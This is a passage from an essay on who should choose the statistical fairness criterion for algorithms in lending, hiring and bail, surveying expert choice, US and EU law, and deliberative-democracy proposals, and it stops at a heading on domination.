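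Holm does not say how much accuracy should be given up for a fairer distribution. Someone therefore has to choose a fairness criterion before anyone can tell whether the results are good enough to make the procedure legitimate, so good results cannot give that person the right to choose. Holm also limits the argument to referrals and similar decisions, and excludes choices about treatment, where the patient's own values count. The argument seems even harder to extend to bail and welfare investigations, because the people flagged bear a burden for the benefit of others.

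### A guide for developers

Practical guides are meant to give developers this kind of expertise. In *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI*, Ruf and Detyniecki (2021) present the Fairness Compass, a decision tree in which the answers to a series of questions determine the criterion. Both work for the insurer AXA, and their main example is an insurer that wants to flag suspicious claims for investigation. The table gives one possible set of answers, assuming the insurer's records show more fraud among men than women.

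| Question | The insurer's answer | Value judgement? |
|---|---|---|
| Does a policy call for boosting a disadvantaged group? | No | Yes |
| If so, should groups have equal numbers or equal proportions? | Does not arise | Yes |
| Do base rates differ, and should the criterion reflect that? | Yes, the gap in fraud is real | Yes, plus evidence about causes |
| Is there a reliable record of the truth? | Yes, from investigating a random sample of claims | Mostly factual |
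| If not, can developers correct human bias in the records? | Does not arise | Mostly factual |
| Do other variables justify a gap between groups? | No | Yes |
| Does precision matter more than the share of true cases caught? | Yes, because a flag burdens the customer | Yes |
| Should the output be a score or a yes/no label? | A label | No |
| Which errors matter most? | Flagging honest customers | Yes |

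These answers lead to equal precision. If the insurer instead decided that its records exaggerate fraud among men because it used to investigate them more closely, the guide would point to equal selection rates. Six of the nine questions call for a value judgement, and the data would be the same whichever way the insurer answered those six.

The guide's advice on precision itself involves a judgement. Ruf and Detyniecki suggest that precision often matters more when a flag has punitive consequences. In the COMPAS dispute, that would favour Northpointe, although ProPublica objected to the false positive rate because of what a high score could do to a defendant. Someone following the guide might not choose precision anyway. Ruf and Detyniecki note that the truth about reoffending is not immediately available, and where there is no reliable record, they recommend criteria such as equal selection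 rates, which neither side had proposed.

Ruf and Detyniecki say other answers are possible and that they want to support the decision, not impose one. They also encourage developers to record their reasons and share them with users. Customers could then read why the insurer chose its criterion, but the insurer, which has a financial interest in the answers, would still be the one answering the questions.

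The question about base rates probably takes the most knowledge. In *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?*, Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022) give the example of a bank whose clerks are more lenient with men about repayment deadlines, so that women appear to pay late more often. In other cases, a gap is real but results from unequal chances earlier in life. Weerts and colleagues point out that no one can tell the cause from the data alone, and that the right criterion also depends on what claim people have to the benefit. A former clerk or the women who missed those deadlines might know more about them than a statistician would.

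### Being right and being entitled to decide

Specialists disagree even about calibration, the one criterion Hedden keeps. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, argues that in ordinary hiring, people do not think a lack of calibration is unfair bias. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, weigh the moral arguments for calibration against those for equal error rates.

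There can be a right answer even when people disagree, because some of them may be mistaken. Further work can also narrow a dispute. *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2024) proposes a condition called Spanning that is weaker than calibration, so any calibrated score meets it. Unlike calibration, Spanning is compatible with equal error rates outside trivial cases. If fairness requires only Spanning, part of the conflict disappears, and no one would have learned that from a vote. But a lender that needs a criterion this year cannot wait for philosophers to agree. It has to decide which of them to listen to, so much of the power stays with whoever picks the experts.

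Knowing the right answer would still not entitle an expert to impose it. A patient is entitled to refuse a treatment even if the doctor is right that it is the best one. Wielinga and Buijsman argue that people should have a say in the systems that affect them even if this does not improve the results, because listening to people is part of treating them as equals. They cite an experiment by Lee and colleagues (2019) in which people could discuss and change an algorithm's division of goods. Participants considered the procedure fairer when they had this control, although 80% of the groups changed nothing. The participants may have valued having a say, or they may have looked for a better division and found none.

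A defender of expert choice can reply that a right to be heard does not include a right to decide. The comparison with medicine is also limited, because a patient who refuses treatment mainly affects their own health, while a borrower who rejects a lender's fairness criterion is often asking for one that would shift mistakes onto other borrowers.

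## The case for leaving the choice to legislatures, regulators and courts

A fairness criterion that suits one borrower can shift mistakes onto another, and democracies already have institutions for settling such conflicts. Legislatures decide whose interests take priority, regulators fill in the details, and courts hear people who think they were wronged. On this view, the same institutions should set the fairness criterion for loans, jobs and bail. Lenders should not choose their own criterion, just as they do not choose their own tax rate, and there would be no need for a special panel of borrowers.

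The Knight Institute's *The Democratic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* supports this view by treating an AI system as public policy in computational form. One example is a model that predicts who will succeed as a teacher, built to keep false positives low while tolerating more false negatives. Someone has to decide how many good teachers to turn away to avoid hiring a bad one, and that would be a policy decision even without a computer. *Power to the People?* (2022) is sympathetic to participation but holds that democratic institutions and laws are better suited to deciding and codifying some norms.

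### Five objections to wider participation

*Against “Democratizing AI”* (Himmelreich, 2022) opposes the demand that more people take part in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. Its five objections are not specifically about fairness criteria, but they all apply to proposals to let affected people choose the criterion.

Himmelreich first objects that the call to democratise AI does not answer any real demand for legitimation. *Beyond Participatory AI* (Maas and Moreno Inglés, 2024) sets out the reasoning. Participation is expensive and slow, and it may lead to worse decisions. These drawbacks can be worth accepting where power is coercive, pervasively affects people's lives, or draws them into a cooperative system. Himmelreich argues that AI creates none of these conditions by itself. For instance, a risk score matters at a bail hearing because the court can jail people, a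 power it had before it used the software.

Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that people in digital societies cannot opt out of AI in medicine, finance and the courts, which makes it coercive in a broad sense. That sense may be too broad, since nobody can easily opt out of the electricity grid either, and engineers set its voltage without a public vote. Wielinga and Buijsman's reply is better because it accepts Himmelreich's own test. Systems that check benefit claims are plainly coercive, and Wielinga and Buijsman cite research on Dutch municipalities where civil servants introduced algorithms without a policy decision by the government. A council may have democratic authority even though none of its members chose the criterion. The choice then needs legitimation, but a vote of the elected council could provide it.

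Himmelreich also considers participation redundant because it overlaps with existing governance. Wielinga and Buijsman answer that any general law leaves important choices open. A law requiring a watermark on AI-generated work, for example, would not mean that the public had agreed to let employers replace translators with AI. Similarly, a ban on discriminatory lending leaves open whether a lender should aim for equal precision or equal error rates. They accept that further participation is redundant in principle where a democratic law specifically allows or forbids something, provided lawmakers took proper account of the groups affected.

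The third objection is that participation leads to injustice because the most marginalised people lack the time, money and connections to take part, so the process may mostly involve other people. Wielinga and Buijsman would pay participants and concentrate on governance, which demands less of their labour than design. They concede that benefit claimants who are unable to work may also be unable to participate, and would need their interests represented in other ways. Maas and Moreno Inglés would involve representative groups instead of everyone. *The urban right to AI* (2026) points out that cities already pay for consultation on physical infrastructure, and suggests comparing the cost of participation with that of a harmful system. These replies work fairly well for a city's welfare algorithm but less well for a small employer buying hiring software, whereas one statute could cover every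 such employer.

Himmelreich's fourth objection is that democratisation is morally short-sighted because the public overlooks some moral problems and creates others. Borrowers invited to choose a criterion might, for example, neglect people whom the lender had discouraged from applying. *The urban right to AI* acknowledges that organised interests can capture a participatory body and that local deliberation can reproduce exclusion. Wielinga and Buijsman also distrust simple majority votes and want explicit representation for oppressed groups. But legislatures can also neglect minorities, so the objection favours legislatures only if rights and courts protect minorities better than a well-designed panel would.

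The last objection is that participation is the wrong remedy for the injustices that prompt calls for it. A vote on a discriminatory hiring tool, for example, may leave the discrimination in place. Wielinga and Buijsman think a process that represented oppressed groups and gave their views real weight would probably help, but they do not test this. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) go further and classify eight common sceptical arguments as misconceptions, though they accept that democratisation may have drawbacks.

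Himmelreich proposes improving the democratic quality of the administrative and executive parts of government, not freeing AI from democratic control. For a fairness criterion, this could mean that a welfare agency publishes the criterion it intends to use, hears objections and answers for it to elected officials. This would work only if public bodies made the choice, and so far they have mostly left it open.

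### The four-fifths rule

American employment law comes closest to naming a criterion. Four federal bodies adopted the four-fifths rule in 1978 as part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. If an employer selects 40% of the men who apply and 30% of the women, the women's selection rate is 0.75 times the men's. That is below 0.8, so regulators would generally treat it as evidence that the procedure harms women's chances.

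The rule requires selection rates to be roughly equal. Counting selections rather than rejections affects the result, because the same employer rejects 60% of the men and 70% of the women, a ratio of 0.86. The lending example from the first section shows how the rule treats other criteria. If the two groups were applying for jobs, and the employer accepted everyone the system did not flag, the results would be as follows.

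| Criterion the system meets | Group A accepted | Group B accepted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal precision | 50% | 80% | 0.63 |
| Equal error rates | 55% | 70% | 0.79 |
| Equal selection rates | 80% | 80% | 1.00 |

Both criteria at issue in the COMPAS dispute would fall short here. The employer might still be allowed to keep either system, because a low ratio only starts an inquiry. Under disparate impact doctrine, a practice can be unlawful because of its effects even if nobody intended to discriminate. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) describes how such cases have worked. The plaintiff shows that a specific practice caused a significant disparity, and the employer then shows that the practice serves a legitimate business purpose. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists.

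At that last step, a court can in effect decide that an employer should have used a different system. But it does so only after somebody sues over a system already in use, and rejected applicants seldom have the data to know that they could sue.

Congress has been stricter about methods than about goals. Since 1991, it has barred employers from using different cut-off scores for different races or sexes on employment tests. An employer that wants equal selection rates therefore has to change the test or the way it recruits.

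### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, prescribes a measure. Each year, an employer that uses an automated tool for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor calculate the ratio used in the four-fifths rule for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and combinations of the two. For a tool that produces scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

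The city chose to measure whether selection rates are equal, but it set no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.75 must publish that figure but may keep using the tool. Since the published figure could help a rejected applicant sue under other laws, employers with the worst results have the most reason not to publish.

Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18, which is the source of the 5% figure given earlier. The rest were not necessarily breaking the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do.

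Enforcement has also been weak. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the responsible city department had received only two complaints in about two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, whereas the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. A regulator that relies on complaints will receive few from applicants who don't know that software assessed them.

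### What the EU AI Act leaves to standards

The European Union AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, credit scoring, eligibility for public benefits and parts of criminal justice. Developers of high-risk systems must examine their data for biases that could affect fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. The systems must also achieve an appropriate level of accuracy.

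The Act does not name equal selection rates, equal error rates, equal precision or any other statistical criterion, and it sets no limit on the gap between groups. Bambauer and Zarsky (2025), in *Fair-Enough AI*, note that the Act requires privacy, accuracy and protection against bias without setting minimum levels or saying which should take priority when they conflict. A developer choosing between a system with equal precision and one with equal error rates could not learn from the Act which to sell.

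Technical standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations, to write them. Their members are national standards bodies, which send experts, many from industry, to the drafting committees. Developers do not have to follow the standards, but most will probably want to, because once the Commission has accepted a standard, a system that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

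A standard that prescribed one way of measuring bias would settle much of the choice for the whole European market. *From technology to democracy recalibrating AI governance* notes that standards under the Act shape the values that govern AI systems, and argues that the expert-driven process of setting them is not inherently democratic. How democratic it is depends on who can take part, how openly they deliberate and to whom they answer. A standard could instead require developers only to choose a measure and document their reasons, which would leave the choice with them.

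None of this binds developers yet. Most of the duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, Europeans who suspect unfair treatment must rely mainly on older discrimination and data protection law.

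### The American retreat from disparate impact

While Europe postponed its rules, the US federal government was retreating from its existing ones. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to make enforcement of disparate impact a low priority. Knappenberger reports that in June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) are unconstitutional. The office reasoned that the guidelines allow liability for unequal effects without regard to an employer's likely intent and press employers to make decisions based on race.

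The opinion would make cases much harder for plaintiffs to win. Employers would only have to show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose, and courts would presume that aptitude tests and similar procedures are job-related. Plaintiffs would have to prove that the practice itself caused the disparity and that an alternative would serve the employer equally well. An employer with a ratio of 0.75 would seldom have to change its software.

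Other agencies acted over the summer. ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports that the department will no longer treat a school policy that disproportionately harms one group as discriminatory unless the discrimination is intentional. According to NT Lakis' *OPM removes Uniform Guidelines references from federal hiring regulations*, federal hiring rules stopped referring to the Uniform Guidelines on 31 July, though agencies must still use job-related procedures. Appel's *FTC pares back disparate impact* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, also reduced its use of disparate impact in August. According to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*, the commission's reasons were that such cases exceed its authority and effectively require companies to decide by race.

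The EEOC may soon rescind the four-fifths rule. The National Law Review reports that the agency's agenda projected final action on rescinding its guidelines in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. In July, the EEOC (2026) also proposed to stop requiring employers, unions and schools to report counts of their workers by race and sex. These reports are one of the few ways regulators can notice that an employer's workforce looks unusual, though they don't show how a particular hiring tool performs.

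These agencies cannot repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, so rejected applicants can still sue, and courts do not have to follow the Justice Department's opinion. The Supreme Court could narrow the doctrine, and a case that may affect employment law is on its way there, according to Law360's *Employment Authority*. The federal executive has rejected comparisons of selection rates without replacing them with another fairness criterion, which gives employers more freedom to choose a criterion or use none.

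States have moved in the other direction, but Illinois and California also don't prescribe a particular statistical test. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against protected groups. California's employment rules, in force since October 2025, make an employer's bias testing relevant to discrimination claims.

Colorado's 2024 law, the most ambitious of any state's, required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", which it defined as unlawful differential treatment or impact. The definition covered unequal effects but did not specify which ones counted, so a company could not have told from it whether to compare selection rates or error rates. Legislators postponed the law's start from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law that relies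 mainly on notices and explanations to the people affected. The new law is due to apply from January 2027.

President Trump had criticised the original Colorado law in a December 2025 executive order, saying it might force AI models to produce false results to avoid unequal effects. The legal dispute stems from a disagreement about fairness criteria like the one between ProPublica and Northpointe. The president favours accurate prediction, while Colorado's legislators are more concerned about unequal effects.

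### Abdication, or room for context

Bambauer and Zarsky accuse lawmakers of abdicating their responsibility. They imagine a state court system choosing among three tools for predicting whether defendants would be dangerous if released before trial.

| Tool | Accuracy | Errors across race and sex | Personal data used |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fairly high | Overstates risk more often for black and male defendants | Less |
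| B | Slightly lower for every group | No bias | Less |
| C | As high as A | No bias | More, including sensitive data |

They argue that the official frameworks in Europe and the United States would not help the court choose. These documents promise accuracy, privacy and freedom from bias as though a system could always have all three. Regulators can later criticise any of the tools for whichever quality it lacks.

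A loan example in the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) shows the difficulty of choosing a fairness criterion. Researchers invented three loan applicants who were identical except for the university they had attended. A lender's model set a higher price for the graduate of Howard, a historically black university, than for the graduate of New York University. The *Blueprint* presents this as discrimination. Bambauer and Zarsky ask whether the price gap alone is enough to show discrimination, or whether it must also be true that black borrowers default less often than white borrowers offered the same terms. They also ask how much accuracy the lender should give up, since less accurate pricing could raise interest rates for everyone.

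Some unfair systems can be improved without such a sacrifice. One medical algorithm used past spending as a stand-in for need and so underestimated how ill black patients were. A better stand-in could make it more accurate and less biased. The charge of abdication applies to systems that have no easy improvements left.

Bambauer and Zarsky do not think regulators set out to trap anyone. A lawmaker who openly sacrifices one value will anger the people who care most about it, so endorsing every value is safer. This weakens the case for legislatures, because the accountability to voters that entitles them to choose also gives them a reason to avoid choosing.

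Vagueness is defensible, though, because the AI Act applies to recruiters, banks and courts, and no single criterion suits all of them. Equal selection rates might be a reasonable aim in hiring, but in diabetes screening they would harm patients, as the previous section showed. A legislature that wrote one criterion into a general law would impose it nationwide, even where it does harm, and a statute takes longer to correct than software.

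This reply justifies leaving the criterion out of a general law, but not out of every law. Legislatures make such choices for particular sectors. The US Affordable Care Act forbids health insurers to consider existing illnesses when setting prices, even though illness predicts costs very well. As Bambauer and Zarsky explain, Congress made healthier people subsidise sicker ones. Voters could see and argue about who would pay and who would benefit. A law on bail or lending could be just as specific and let regulators adjust the permitted gap as evidence came in.

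Until a statute, regulation or court ruling settles the conflict, Bambauer and Zarsky would let developers choose. They would count almost any conscientious and well-considered ranking of values as "fair enough", as long as the system is not needlessly bad in some respect. This would improve on choosing by habit and protect companies from penalties for breaking a rule that nobody had written. But a conscientious developer can still prefer the criterion that suits its customers, and the people being scored would have no more control than before.

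Where the law does not set a fairness criterion, different people choose it in different settings. In American hiring, vendors and employers choose, subject to an occasional lawsuit. In Europe a standards committee may choose, and in government offices the choice may fall to civil servants who bought or built a system on their own authority. The philosopher Pak-Hang Wong wants public regulation of the choice for this reason. A legislature that cannot agree on a criterion can still decide who should choose it, as works council laws and local approval ordinances do for some workplace and police technology.

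## The case for public deliberation

Without naming a fairness criterion itself, the public regulation Wong wants would make whoever chooses one explain the choice to the people it affects, answer their objections and reconsider when an objection is good. The idea comes from deliberative democracy, the political theory that a decision is legitimate if it results from a public exchange of reasons. Its defenders expect informed people acting in good faith to keep disagreeing about fairness, however much evidence they share.

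### From conflicting criteria to a political question

In *Democratizing Algorithmic Fairness*, Wong rejects the "technical view", in which researchers start from a given definition of fairness and look for the most accurate algorithm that meets it.

1. The technical view works only if people already agree on what fairness means.
2. They don't agree, and because they differ over values rather than methods, a better algorithm cannot end the dispute.
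3. The impossibility theorems mean that a system meeting one criterion will usually violate another, so someone can always challenge the choice.
4. Fairness also competes with other goods. Releasing more defendants to equalise error rates, for example, may put the public at greater risk, which some people would call unfair in itself.
5. Each criterion favours some people's interests over others'.
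6. People whom a decision exposes to serious risk have a claim to take part in it.
7. Choosing a criterion is therefore a political question first, and the technical work comes second.

Disagreement alone would not establish this conclusion, so Wong assumes that at least some of the competing choices are equally justifiable. This is probably true of the city's options for rides to court, but equal screening rates for diabetes are less justifiable than the alternatives. Wong accepts that the technical view is good enough where a definition of fairness is uncontroversial, but somebody still has to judge which cases are uncontroversial.

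Wong also explains why researchers should not just take their definition of fairness from existing law. Discrimination law mostly protects familiar characteristics such as race and sex, but an algorithm can disadvantage people through patterns that no legislator has considered.

### An idea from health care rationing

Even the richest countries cannot pay for every treatment that would help someone. Most people think the sickest patients deserve some priority, but they disagree about how much health others should give up for them. The philosopher Norman Daniels and the physician James Sabin developed a framework for such decisions called accountability for reasonableness. *Does accountability for reasonableness work?* explains the framework's premise that people can agree on a fair process more easily than on principles.

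The framework separates a right decision from a legitimate one. *From General Principles to Procedural Values* gives the example of a "not guilty" verdict, which someone can accept after a fair trial while believing the defendant did it. Similarly, a borrower might think a lender picked the wrong fairness criterion and still accept that it chose properly. Wong sees the same problem in health care and lending, because a health service lacks the money to meet every reasonable claim and a lender faces a mathematical limit on which fairness criteria it can satisfy together.

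The lender example from the first section illustrates what the framework would require. The lender has 1,000 applicants in each group, and its first rule gave equal precision. Suppose it is considering a rule that gives equal selection rates instead, and that this rule would still refuse 700 people in total. The figures for the alternative are invented.

| | Equal precision, A | Equal precision, B | Equal selection rates, A | Equal selection rates, B |
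|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 500 | 200 | 350 | 350 |
| Refused, would have defaulted | 350 | 140 | 280 | 175 |
| Refused, would have repaid | 150 | 60 | 70 | 175 |
| Precision | 70% | 70% | 80% | 50% |
| Reliable applicants refused | 30% | 7.5% | 14% | 22% |
| Accepted, will default | 150 | 60 | 220 | 25 |

To meet both criteria, the lender would have to refuse safer applicants in group A while lending to riskier ones in the same group, which would be hard to defend to anyone.

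The framework's publicity condition requires the lender to publish its choice and its reasons. Wong adds that the lender must explain in plain language who gains and who loses, and that the choice is illegitimate otherwise. Besides naming predictive parity as its criterion, the lender would have to say that it expects to refuse 30% of reliable applicants in group A and 7.5% in group B, and that the alternative would change those figures to 14% and 22%. It should also say whether it measures the gap between groups as a difference or a ratio, because *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) warns that switching between the two can hide possible discrimination. For instance, refusal rates of 2% and 4% differ by only two percentage points, but the second is double the first.

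The relevance condition requires the lender to rely on reasons that "fair-minded" people, meaning those who want terms they can justify to each other, would accept as relevant. The lender could say that a refusal should be equally well founded in either group. A critic could reply that group A's higher default rate reflects past discrimination, so its members should not also bear more refusals. Both reasons seem relevant, as does the cost of 35 more bad loans under equal selection rates. The condition would exclude reasons such as the loan officers' preference for dealing with group B, but it would not settle which criterion to use.

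The third condition, revision and appeals, lets people challenge the criterion as well as their own loan refusals. If someone later showed that the lender had recorded late payments more strictly in group A, the lender would have to reconsider the criterion. Applicants who weren't consulted at first would also get a hearing. The fourth condition, regulation, requires someone to enforce the other three. *Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions* describes a version in which enforcement can be voluntary, but Wong thinks private companies need public agencies to enforce the conditions. The agency would check how the lender chose the criterion but leave the choice to the lender.

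### Badano's stricter test

Badano (2017) objects in *If You're a Rawlsian, How Come You're So Close to Utilitarianism* that the relevance condition lets in too many reasons. NICE, which advises the British health service on what to fund, endorses the framework. NICE weighs value for money against the severity of a disease, how innovative a drug is, benefits at the end of life and several other considerations. When these conflict, officials have to rely on intuition, which nobody else can check, so powerful interests can influence the result unnoticed.

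Badano illustrates the pressure with the breast cancer drug Herceptin. In 2005, newspapers, patient groups and politicians pushed local health authorities to fund it for early-stage cancer before European regulators had assessed its safety for that use. One authority refused at first but agreed after the health secretary met its staff. A lender could likewise announce that, all things considered, it found precision more important, when its real reason was to avoid the 35 bad loans.

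Badano's second objection is that the framework allows small benefits to many people to outweigh a large loss to a few. Badano would replace the relevance condition with full acceptability, which requires decision-makers to look for reasons that every reasonable person could accept. A reasonable person, in this sense, also wants reasons that everyone else could accept. Since any choice creates losers, Badano follows the philosopher Thomas Nagel in favouring the option that is most acceptable to the person who finds it least acceptable. Decision-makers identify this option by comparing people in pairs to see who has the stronger ground for objecting. Wong adopts full acceptability for algorithms and takes it to mean that overall efficiency cannot override the claims of the most vulnerable.

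The test gives the lender two different results, depending on what people can object to. Suppose they can object to the risk they face when they apply. The highest risk under equal precision is a 30% chance of refusal, for reliable applicants in group A. Under equal selection rates, the highest risk is 22%, for reliable applicants in group B. The test then favours equal selection rates, even though the number of reliable people refused rises from 210 to 245.

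But if the objection is instead to being refused, comparing people in pairs produces a tie, because a reliable person who is turned down loses the same loan in either group. Some of the philosophers Badano cites would break the tie by helping the larger number, which favours equal precision. Badano offers the condition only as a direction for research, and Wong acknowledges that it needs more work.

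### Why counting votes is not enough

The lender could instead let applicants vote. Wong considers a similar proposal by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, who asked people online which personal details an algorithm could fairly use and designed one based on their answers. Wong credits them with recognising that fairness is contested and opening the question to the public. The method's weakness is that it adds up preferences without requiring anyone to give reasons or respond to other people's reasons.

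A vote might show that 60% of applicants prefer equal selection rates, but the majority would not learn from it that some reliable people in group B object because no other lender serves their area. Wong thinks that listening to such reasons shows respect for people and helps everyone understand the problem better. The majority might still vote the same way, but they would know what they were asking of the others.

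### Reasons that everyone could accept

People exchanging reasons need some standard for telling good reasons from bad ones. Binns (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, imagines a bank explaining an automated refusal to a loan applicant who rejects the explanation. Judging the dispute by the bank's standards would make accountability a formality, while judging it by the applicant's would let someone who distrusts all statistics block even the most accurate and responsible system.

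Binns's answer is public reason, the idea that those who impose rules on others must justify them by principles that all reasonable people share. A government could not justify a law to atheists by citing Catholic doctrine, even if the doctrine were true. Complaints must meet the same standard. If landlords used to favour tenants of one religion and a new scoring system ends the practice, the favoured tenants cannot justify demanding their old advantage back.

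The approach faces a version of Himmelreich's redundancy objection, since democratic laws already regulate lenders. Binns replies that legislators cannot foresee how every system will develop, and that requiring a company to state its goals and constraints may expose legal violations.

Public reason seems better at excluding bad arguments for a fairness criterion than at determining which criterion to choose. A lender can defend equal precision by appealing to equal treatment of equal risks, and its critics can defend equal selection rates by appealing to equality of opportunity. Reasonable people accept both principles but disagree about which matters more in this case. Binns expects the shared principles to emerge from reflection among equal citizens but does not say what they are.

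### Why an explanation can leave people dependent

Companies and governments could also respond to demands for accountability by explaining individual decisions or publishing technical details. Pamuk's *Beyond Transparency* (2025) argues that both would leave citizens dependent on officials and experts. The paper is about governments, but much of its argument also applies to lenders.

A counterfactual explanation tells someone what would have changed the decision. A lender might say, "You would have got the loan if you had owed $2,000 less." This is useful advice, but it tells the applicant nothing about whether the lender's criterion was fair. Pamuk grants that such advice gives people more power to get what they want. But they have to take it on trust, and whoever selects it gains power over how they live. Pamuk imagines a child protection system telling parents to move house or get mental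 health treatment if they want to keep their child. They could hardly refuse, even if the advice made no sense to them.

When a model's workings are published, most people then depend on experts to interpret them. These experts often come from the companies that build such systems, and they have to decide what counts as bias before they can look for it. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania was unusually open about its tool for screening reports of child maltreatment. It shared data and methods and commissioned outside evaluations. Researchers still disagree about whether the tool is biased, and Pamuk faults the county's officials for not publicly justifying the trade-offs they made.

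Pamuk wants officials to explain what a system is for, what it maximises and under which constraints, and how it distributes benefits and burdens. Pamuk's main example is the algorithm that assigned British school-leavers their A-level grades after exams were cancelled during the Covid-19 pandemic. Almost 40% of students received lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most. The government explained that it had wanted to limit grade inflation and keep the distribution of grades close to that of past years, so people could trace the results to particular choices. Protests followed, and the head of the exams regulator and the education department's most senior civil servant resigned.

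This is good evidence that the public can judge an algorithm without understanding its code. It is weaker evidence that the explanation caused the protests, because students all received their grades at once and could compare them with what they had expected even without the explanation. Refused borrowers seldom know about each other, so the same explanation from a lender might provoke little response.

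Pamuk also criticises Binns for appealing to a standard beyond political dispute and so leaving citizens to receive justifications passively. In Pamuk's account, officials may give partisan reasons that many people reject, and citizens respond through hearings, protests and other political channels. This account is more realistic about politics, but it offers less protection to people with few allies, whom a government can safely ignore.

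### Who counts as fair-minded

Wong reports the criticism that Daniels and Sabin never define "fair-minded" people and explain them only by analogy with footballers who accept the rules because the rules make for a better game. Borrowers and lenders may not agree on what the game is, since a lender may see a loan as a business deal while an applicant sees it as the only way to own a home. The applicant might say that the lender should not score people at all, and whoever decides which participants are fair-minded could dismiss that as unreasonable. *The ethical canary* notes that critics also object to the framework because it disregards some kinds of reasons, such as religious ones.

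People who argue well have an advantage even when everyone may speak. Wong concedes that both the relevance condition and Badano's replacement could exclude people who do not present their views as arguments, and that seeking consensus can suppress differences. Wong suggests drawing on the political theorist Iris Marion Young, who would also make room for greeting, rhetoric and storytelling. A borrower could then describe how being refused a loan drove her to a payday lender, without having to name a criterion. Someone would still need to work out which criterion would have helped her, which brings back some of the dependence on experts that Pamuk describes.

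### Why a private lender would owe anyone reasons

Governments clearly owe citizens a justification because they can force people to obey, whereas a private lender mainly answers to its shareholders. Wong still follows Daniels and Sabin in applying the framework to private organisations, because those organisations also make decisions with high stakes for other people. Binns would hold governments to a stricter standard but points out that companies often have to justify themselves by publicly acceptable principles as well.

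Steingrüber and Baum (2025) give a good reason for doubt in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, which discusses who should choose the values built into AI systems in general. They argue that a system's rules do not coerce people who can easily use another system, just as a supermarket that sells only vegan food coerces nobody if there are other shops nearby.

By this reasoning, a small lender with many competitors would owe applicants less of an explanation than a court owes defendants. But competition does not help borrowers much if every lender buys the same credit score. The firm that supplies the score may then owe more of an explanation than any of the lenders, although most borrowers never deal with it directly.

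### When deliberation ends without agreement

In *EARN Fairness* (2024), Luo, Nakao and colleagues tested whether people could agree on a fairness metric by discussing it. They recruited 18 people with no background in AI, explained eight metrics to each of them, and formed three teams with deliberately mixed preferences. Each team had an hour to reach a unanimous decision for a credit-rating model.

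The first team discarded the less popular options by majority vote. Three members then wanted equal selection rates among people with similar finances, while the other three wanted each person's result to stay the same if only a characteristic such as sex were different. After discussing their reasons, they agreed to use the first criterion as the general rule and the second to review complaints. One participant also came to understand a metric better than they had in the individual session.

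In the second team, everyone explained their favourites in turn, and nobody changed their mind. A vote failed because the members would accept only a unanimous result, so they also tried to combine a group metric with an individual one. Luo and colleagues found that giving reasons had entrenched the team's positions, though three short sessions cannot show how often this happens. People can also agree to combine two criteria that no accurate system could meet together.

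A deliberation therefore needs a way to end. *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* (2026) lists several, including a vote, a compromise and an acceptance of continued disagreement, and asks whether participants recognise the outcome as legitimate. A lender has to process applications in the meantime. Without a deadline and a fallback, it keeps using its existing criterion, and whoever benefits from that criterion has a reason to prolong the deliberation.

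Steingrüber and Baum conclude that expert and democratic justification may each be insufficient alone. Experts cannot prove which values are correct, so they cannot simply dismiss people who disagree as mistaken. They could weight each moral theory by how likely it is to be true and choose the option that does best overall, but they would have to defend that method too.

Democratic procedures have a similar problem, because somebody has to decide who takes part and whether all votes count equally. People can reasonably reject those rules, and a vote on the rules would need rules of its own. People may also agree on too little to guide a decision. For instance, all the applicants might agree that a lender should not act out of prejudice, but that would not rule out either of its criteria.

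Steingrüber and Baum suggest combining public and expert input. For example, the public could identify the considerations that matter, and experts could add any the public had missed. In the lender's case, applicants might explain how a refusal affects them, and statisticians could estimate how many refusals each criterion would cause. Somebody would still have to weigh the results, and Steingrüber and Baum leave open how to divide that work. Under accountability for reasonableness, the lender weighs them. Once it has published relevant reasons and answered the objections, it can keep equal precision even if most applicants remain opposed.

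## The case for giving the decision to the people subject to the system

Accountability for reasonableness leaves the final decision with the lender. A stronger view would give it to the applicants. On this view, the people who bear a system's mistakes have a claim to choose the fairness criterion, even if the lender would choose equally well. Because this is a claim to make the decision, better consultation would not satisfy it.

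The main argument is that whoever sets the criterion dominates the people it disadvantages. This idea of domination goes back to ancient Rome, where a slave whose master let him do as he liked for years was still not considered free, because his freedom to act depended on the master's goodwill.

### Two accounts of domination

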